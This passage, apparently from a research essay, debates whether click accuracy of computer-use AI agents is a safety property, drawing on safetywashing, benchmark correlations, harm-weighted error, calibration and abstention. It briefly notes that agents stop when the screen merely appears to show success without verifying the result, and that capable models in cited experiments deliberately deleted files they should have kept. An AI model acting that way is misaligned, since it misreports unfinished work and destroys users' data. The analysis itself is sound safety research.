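Sometimes the screen itself is misleading. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that type commands, and found that the screen-using agents often stop once the interface appears to show success, without verifying that the software has produced the file or saved the change. A harness could look for the file on disk or the payment in the bank's transaction list, since neither depends on how the agent read the last screenshot.

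## Is grounding accuracy a safety property?

An agent that clicks more accurately will make fewer accidental payments. It will also finish more tasks, so its developer could describe the improvement as a safety gain or as a better product. That choice affects which problems safety researchers work on, what companies can claim as safety progress, and what tests an agent must pass before release.

### The case for calling it safety

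The argument rests on three premises:

1. Wrong clicks cause harm.
2. Neither good intentions nor training to refuse harmful requests prevents them.
3. Ordinary progress in AI will leave too many of them.

There is little doubt that wrong clicks can cause harm. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of deleting an important file and sending confidential information to the wrong person, and point out that a correct click afterwards may not undo the damage. It is less clear how much harm wrong clicks cause, because OpenAI didn't say what caused Operator's 13 errors and none of the developer disclosures described earlier gives a misclick rate.

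Refusal training can't help when an agent means to open an invoice's details but clicks "Pay now", because there is no harmful request to refuse. Asking the agent to check its own click may not help either. Liu and colleagues call this circular, since the agent relies on the same view of the screen for both. But other safeguards don't depend on what the agent believes it is clicking. A harness can look up the element under the click, and an agent that refuses all banking tasks never reaches the payment button.

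A broad definition of safety also supports this view. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues define AI safety as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They argue that some familiar machine-learning faults, such as loss of accuracy on data unlike the training data, should count as safety concerns. An agent that misclicks after a website changes its layout has this fault. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only five tested for well-documented problems that safety evaluations usually overlook.

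Even if misclicks are a safety problem, raising average accuracy isn't necessarily safety research. Liu and colleagues, who argue most directly that misperception is a security problem, mainly recommend an independent check of each click.

### The safetywashing objection

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe the worry behind the opposing view, that developers can present capability improvements as safety advances. They want safety research to pursue goals that are measurably distinct from general progress in AI.

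To test existing safety benchmarks, they combined each chat model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the more capable of two models always gets the better safety score, and they treated anything below 0.4 as low.

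About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, with a correlation of 0.81. But resistance to human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had a correlation of −0.31, so more capable models tended to do slightly worse.

Ren and colleagues didn't test clicking, but the nearest equivalent in their study is ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image models find hard to classify. Scores on it correlated at 0.98 with ordinary image-recognition accuracy, while resistance to images that an attacker had subtly altered correlated at −0.42. If clicking accuracy follows the same pattern as ImageNet-A scores, ordinary misclicks will become rarer as models improve, whether or not developers label that work as safety research.

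Developers also have commercial reasons to improve clicking. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its current flagship model, advertises state-of-the-art computer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists computer use among the model's main improvements. If companies will pay for this work anyway, safety researchers may achieve more elsewhere. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a companion post to the paper, urges researchers to concentrate on problems "that aren't solved with scale".

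Calling grounding accuracy a safety property could also blur priorities. Ren and colleagues describe three ways ordinary research gets labeled as safety research: a safety team does the work, a company wants to look responsible, or a researcher wants a grant. A grounding model that gains five points on a benchmark could get the label in any of these ways, even if it makes just as many accidental payments as before.

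### Replies to the objection

Grounding accuracy can be a safety property even if developers already have commercial reasons to improve it. Car buyers want good brakes, for example, but governments still set braking standards. A developer can sell an agent that usually clicks accurately, while the user bears most of the cost of a rare accidental payment, so the developer may have too little incentive to prevent one.

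The correlation test is also less decisive than it looks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. The table shows how R-Judge results, scored two ways, correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across 20 models.

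| R-Judge score | What it measures | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Average success on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 |
| Specificity | Share of safe records judged safe | 0.16 |

R-Judge would therefore look like a capability test under one score and a separate safety test under the other. The choice of models also matters, since the correlation for specificity was 0.85 among the first nine models tested.

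A correlation also doesn't show how quickly errors disappear. In a comment on adamk and colleagues' post, a reader called nostalgebraist asked what "slope" means in the paper, where the term appears in a diagram but not in the methods. The slope matters a great deal for misclicks because accuracy could improve with every gain in capability, but so slowly that harmful errors remain common for years.

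A low correlation would not prove that clicking accuracy is a safety property either. The correlation might be low only because clicking and reasoning are different skills, as Anthropic's comparison of Claude models suggests.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general scaling would predict. Researchers could similarly test whether a grounding method reduces harmful clicks by more than its gain in accuracy would predict. ConClick showed the opposite pattern on ScreenSpot-Pro, where total misses fell faster than clicks on wrong elements.

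### Will better models be enough?

Liu and colleagues use scores from the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark to argue that larger models won't eliminate grounding errors. *ScreenSpot-Pro*, the paper that introduced the 1,581-instruction benchmark, explains that high resolutions make each target smaller relative to the screenshot.

The table compares the scores in their argument with later ones. The highest score is from LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro*, a public ranking of 20 models.

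| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B, trained specifically for grounding | 18.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with ConClick | 66.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with ConClick and ReClick | 72.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.3% | LLM Stats |

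In the older scores, size alone brought limited gains. Qwen2.5-VL scored 43.6% with 72 billion parameters and 29.0% with 7 billion. The same scores show how much training matters, since OS-Atlas-7B beat the far larger GPT-4o by 18 percentage points. By October 2026, an 8-billion-parameter model with extra training and a second look at the screen missed about half as often as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had.

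Liu and colleagues also cite UI-TARS-72B's 42.5% score on OSWorld as evidence that grounding errors will persist. That score measures completed tasks, so failures of planning and reasoning lower it too.

Arguing from old scores is a wider problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit modelled partly on Ren and colleagues' work, examines how academic papers misstate what AI systems can do. It proposes standards for reporting which model version researchers tested and how they tested it.

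The newer scores call for some caution too. Developers themselves reported all 20 scores in the LLM Stats ranking, and nobody has verified them independently. Results also vary with the test's set-up. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 54.7% in Zhang and colleagues' test but 51.3% when Wang, Jing and colleagues tested it with a single look at each screen.

GPT-5.2 missed 13.7% of the targets, if its score is accurate. That error rate would have to halve about seven times to reach 0.1%. Most everyday screens are easier than these, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but a good benchmark score can still fall far short of the reliability needed for payments.

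Some errors may also persist for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that scaling can't fully overcome limits in an agent's design. A model that receives one screenshot before each click can't detect that a button has moved since then, however well it reads the image. Better models should therefore reduce misclicks more than errors from stale screenshots. Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend that agents try low-effort, exploratory actions before consequential ones. On the invoice page, an agent could move the pointer over a button and check which one lights up before clicking.

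### What an average says about rare clicks

An agent could get a perfect score on ScreenSpot-Pro and still be too unreliable to make payments unsupervised. With no misses in 1,581 cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate would be about 0.19%. In the earlier cost comparison, letting an agent risk a $1,250 payment without asking was worthwhile only if its error rate was below 0.02%.

Even that limit applies only to screens like those in the test. ScreenSpot-Pro tests models on professional software such as Photoshop and Premiere, where relatively few buttons are likely to send money or messages. A model's error rate on payment pages could be higher or lower than its benchmark average.

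Yu and colleagues found a similar gap between scores and risk in safety benchmarks generally. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often that request occurs in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, but the hateful or toxic requests were almost three times as common. By their formula, users would receive about six times as many harmful responses to those requests as to the self-harm ones, even though the refusal rates look similar.

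A developer could measure the click error rate separately on payment pages, email forms and file managers, then weight each rate by how often the agent uses that interface. This would show where errors occur most often but not how much harm each one does.

### When better agents do more

Users may give a more accurate agent more work and watch it less closely. Expected harm would then depend on both changes:

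expected harm = unsupervised risky clicks × error rate × average cost of an error

A "risky click" here is any click where a miss could make a payment or send or delete something, including a click on a harmless target near a dangerous button. In the table's invented example, the error rate halves but the number of risky clicks quadruples.

| | Unsupervised risky clicks a month | Error rate | Errors a month |
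|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 |
| Later agent | 40,000 | 0.1% | 40 |

Suppose an agent's error rate per click halves and its users get four times as much done with it. Each click is safer, but if the average error does as much harm as before, total expected harm doubles. A user deciding whether to delegate one payment should care about the error rate, while a bank or regulator may care more about total harm.

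The total harm should also be compared with the harm people would cause doing the same work. Suppose people would otherwise have made the extra 30,000 clicks themselves, and that their errors would be as harmful as the agent's. Handing the work to the later agent then reduces total harm if those people would have made more than 20 errors, or one in 1,500 clicks, and increases it if they would have made fewer.

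There is only indirect evidence on whether supervision falls as agents improve. In the interviews described earlier, users complained about frequent confirmation prompts, which gives developers a reason to reduce them. But in OpenAI's tests between January 2025 and March 2026, its agents requested confirmation for 91% to 94% of risky actions, with no clear decline. Those tests don't show whether users read the prompts or how many risky clicks agents make unsupervised. To test the exposure argument, a developer would have to publish that number alongside the error rate for successive models.

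Agents may do more work without clicking on screen coordinates more often, because agents that write code can often refer to page elements directly. But as OpenAI points out, a single piece of code can combine many actions. There may therefore be fewer chances for anyone to notice a mistake.

### Accuracy as capability, harm as safety

A middle position treats raw accuracy as a capability and reserves the word "safety" for three other measures: harm-weighted error, calibration and abstention. Harm-weighted error replaces the count of misses with their cost:

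harm-weighted error = total cost of wrong clicks ÷ number of test clicks

Suppose two models each make 10,000 test clicks. A harmless miss costs $0.10 in wasted time, and an accidental payment costs $1,250.

| | Misses | Accidental payments | Total cost | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 2 | $2,549.80 | $0.25 |
| Model B | 700 | 0 | $70.00 | $0.007 |

Model A is more accurate, but its misses do about 36 times as much harm. The test still doesn't prove that Model B is safer. Two accidental payments could easily be bad luck, and a model that makes none in 10,000 clicks could still average up to three per 10,000. Harm-weighted measures need much larger tests than accuracy does, because a few very harmful errors account for most of the total.

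Someone also has to decide how severe each error is. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The amount of a mistaken payment is a starting point for rating its severity, but an email that reveals someone's medical history is much harder to rate.

Ren and colleagues would probably object that harm-weighted error can fall just because a model becomes more accurate. Reporting the average harm per miss is one answer, because that average doesn't automatically fall when misses become rarer. But it can mislead users. With ConClick and ReClick, the average miss on ScreenSpot-Pro may have become more dangerous even though the model clicked fewer wrong elements in total. Users benefit from a lower total, whichever measure best isolates safety research.

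Researchers can measure calibration more independently of accuracy if they choose the right metric. Ren and colleagues compared two common metrics across chat models. The Brier score, which measures the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. Root mean squared calibration error, which compares stated confidence only with how often the model is right at that confidence, correlated at 0.20.

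For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a term that shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy. Lower is better for both metrics.

| | Right | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model D | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model D has a better Brier score than Model C because it is right more often, even though only Model C's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. A developer who reported only the Brier score could present an ordinary gain in accuracy as better calibration.

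Abstention can also move independently of accuracy. Wang, Jing and colleagues list several models' results on OSWorld-G, including its 54 impossible instructions.

| Model | Overall score | Impossible instructions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.2% | 38.9% |
| GTA1-72B | 66.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with AdaGround | 76.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with AdaGround | 79.3% | 14.8% |

Gemini's test used different wording for the instructions, so its overall score isn't strictly comparable. The two Qwen models used the same method and settings, and the larger, more accurate one declined only 8 of the impossible instructions, while the smaller one declined 15. A developer who chose between them by overall score would get the agent that more often clicks when it shouldn't click at all.

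However, an agent can get a perfect abstention score by never clicking. R-Judge has a similar weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues calculated that a program that labels every record "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of 21 real models. A test of abstention therefore also has to report how often the agent declines tasks that can be done.

Combining these measures into one grounding safety score would hide such trade-offs. Wang, Han and colleagues found that safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it labeled only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe.

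These measures don't cover agents that see the screen correctly and still make harmful choices, as the capable models in the AutoElicit experiments did. An agent could pass every test of click accuracy and still deliberately delete files it should have kept.

### What each view would require before release

The views lead to different tests for a new agent. The requirements in the table are illustrations, not existing rules.

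| View | Requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is a safety property | At least 95% on a public clicking test | A pass reveals little about rare, costly errors |
| Misperception is a security problem | An independent check of every click | Some screens give the check little to work with, and false alarms interrupt tasks |
| Accuracy is only a capability | No clicking test, only tests of matters such as refusals and resistance to malicious instructions | An agent that often pays by accident could pass |
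| Harm, calibration and abstention are safety measures | A limit on harmful errors, plus tests of confidence and of declining impossible tasks | The tests are large, and people may dispute the costs |

An accuracy threshold is the easiest option to enforce, but it encourages developers to improve whichever clicks are most common in the test. Having no threshold avoids safetywashing but leaves market pressure and the courts to deal with accidental payments. A limit on harmful errors comes closest to what users need and resembles established safety engineering, which, as Yu and colleagues note, sets target probabilities for dangerous failures.

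Suppose a standard allowed at most one accidental payment, message or deletion per 10,000 tasks. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 test tasks without such an error. That is a lot, but OpenAI has already run a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks. The test sites would need realistic buttons, with payments simulated so that mistakes do no harm.

The limit could also become stricter as use grows. If regulators accepted ten harmful errors a month, an agent that performed 100,000 tasks a month would be allowed one per 10,000 tasks. At 400,000 tasks, the limit would be one per 40,000, and the developer would need about 120,000 error-free test tasks to show that the agent met it. This would address the exposure argument, but it would penalize popular agents even when they replaced less accurate people. A regulator could avoid that by setting the limit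 relative to the human error rate on the same tasks, if someone measured that rate.

Such a standard should apply to the whole agent, including the harness, because the same model can be much safer when software checks each click. If the developer removed that check, or switched from element references to coordinates, the agent would need a new test.
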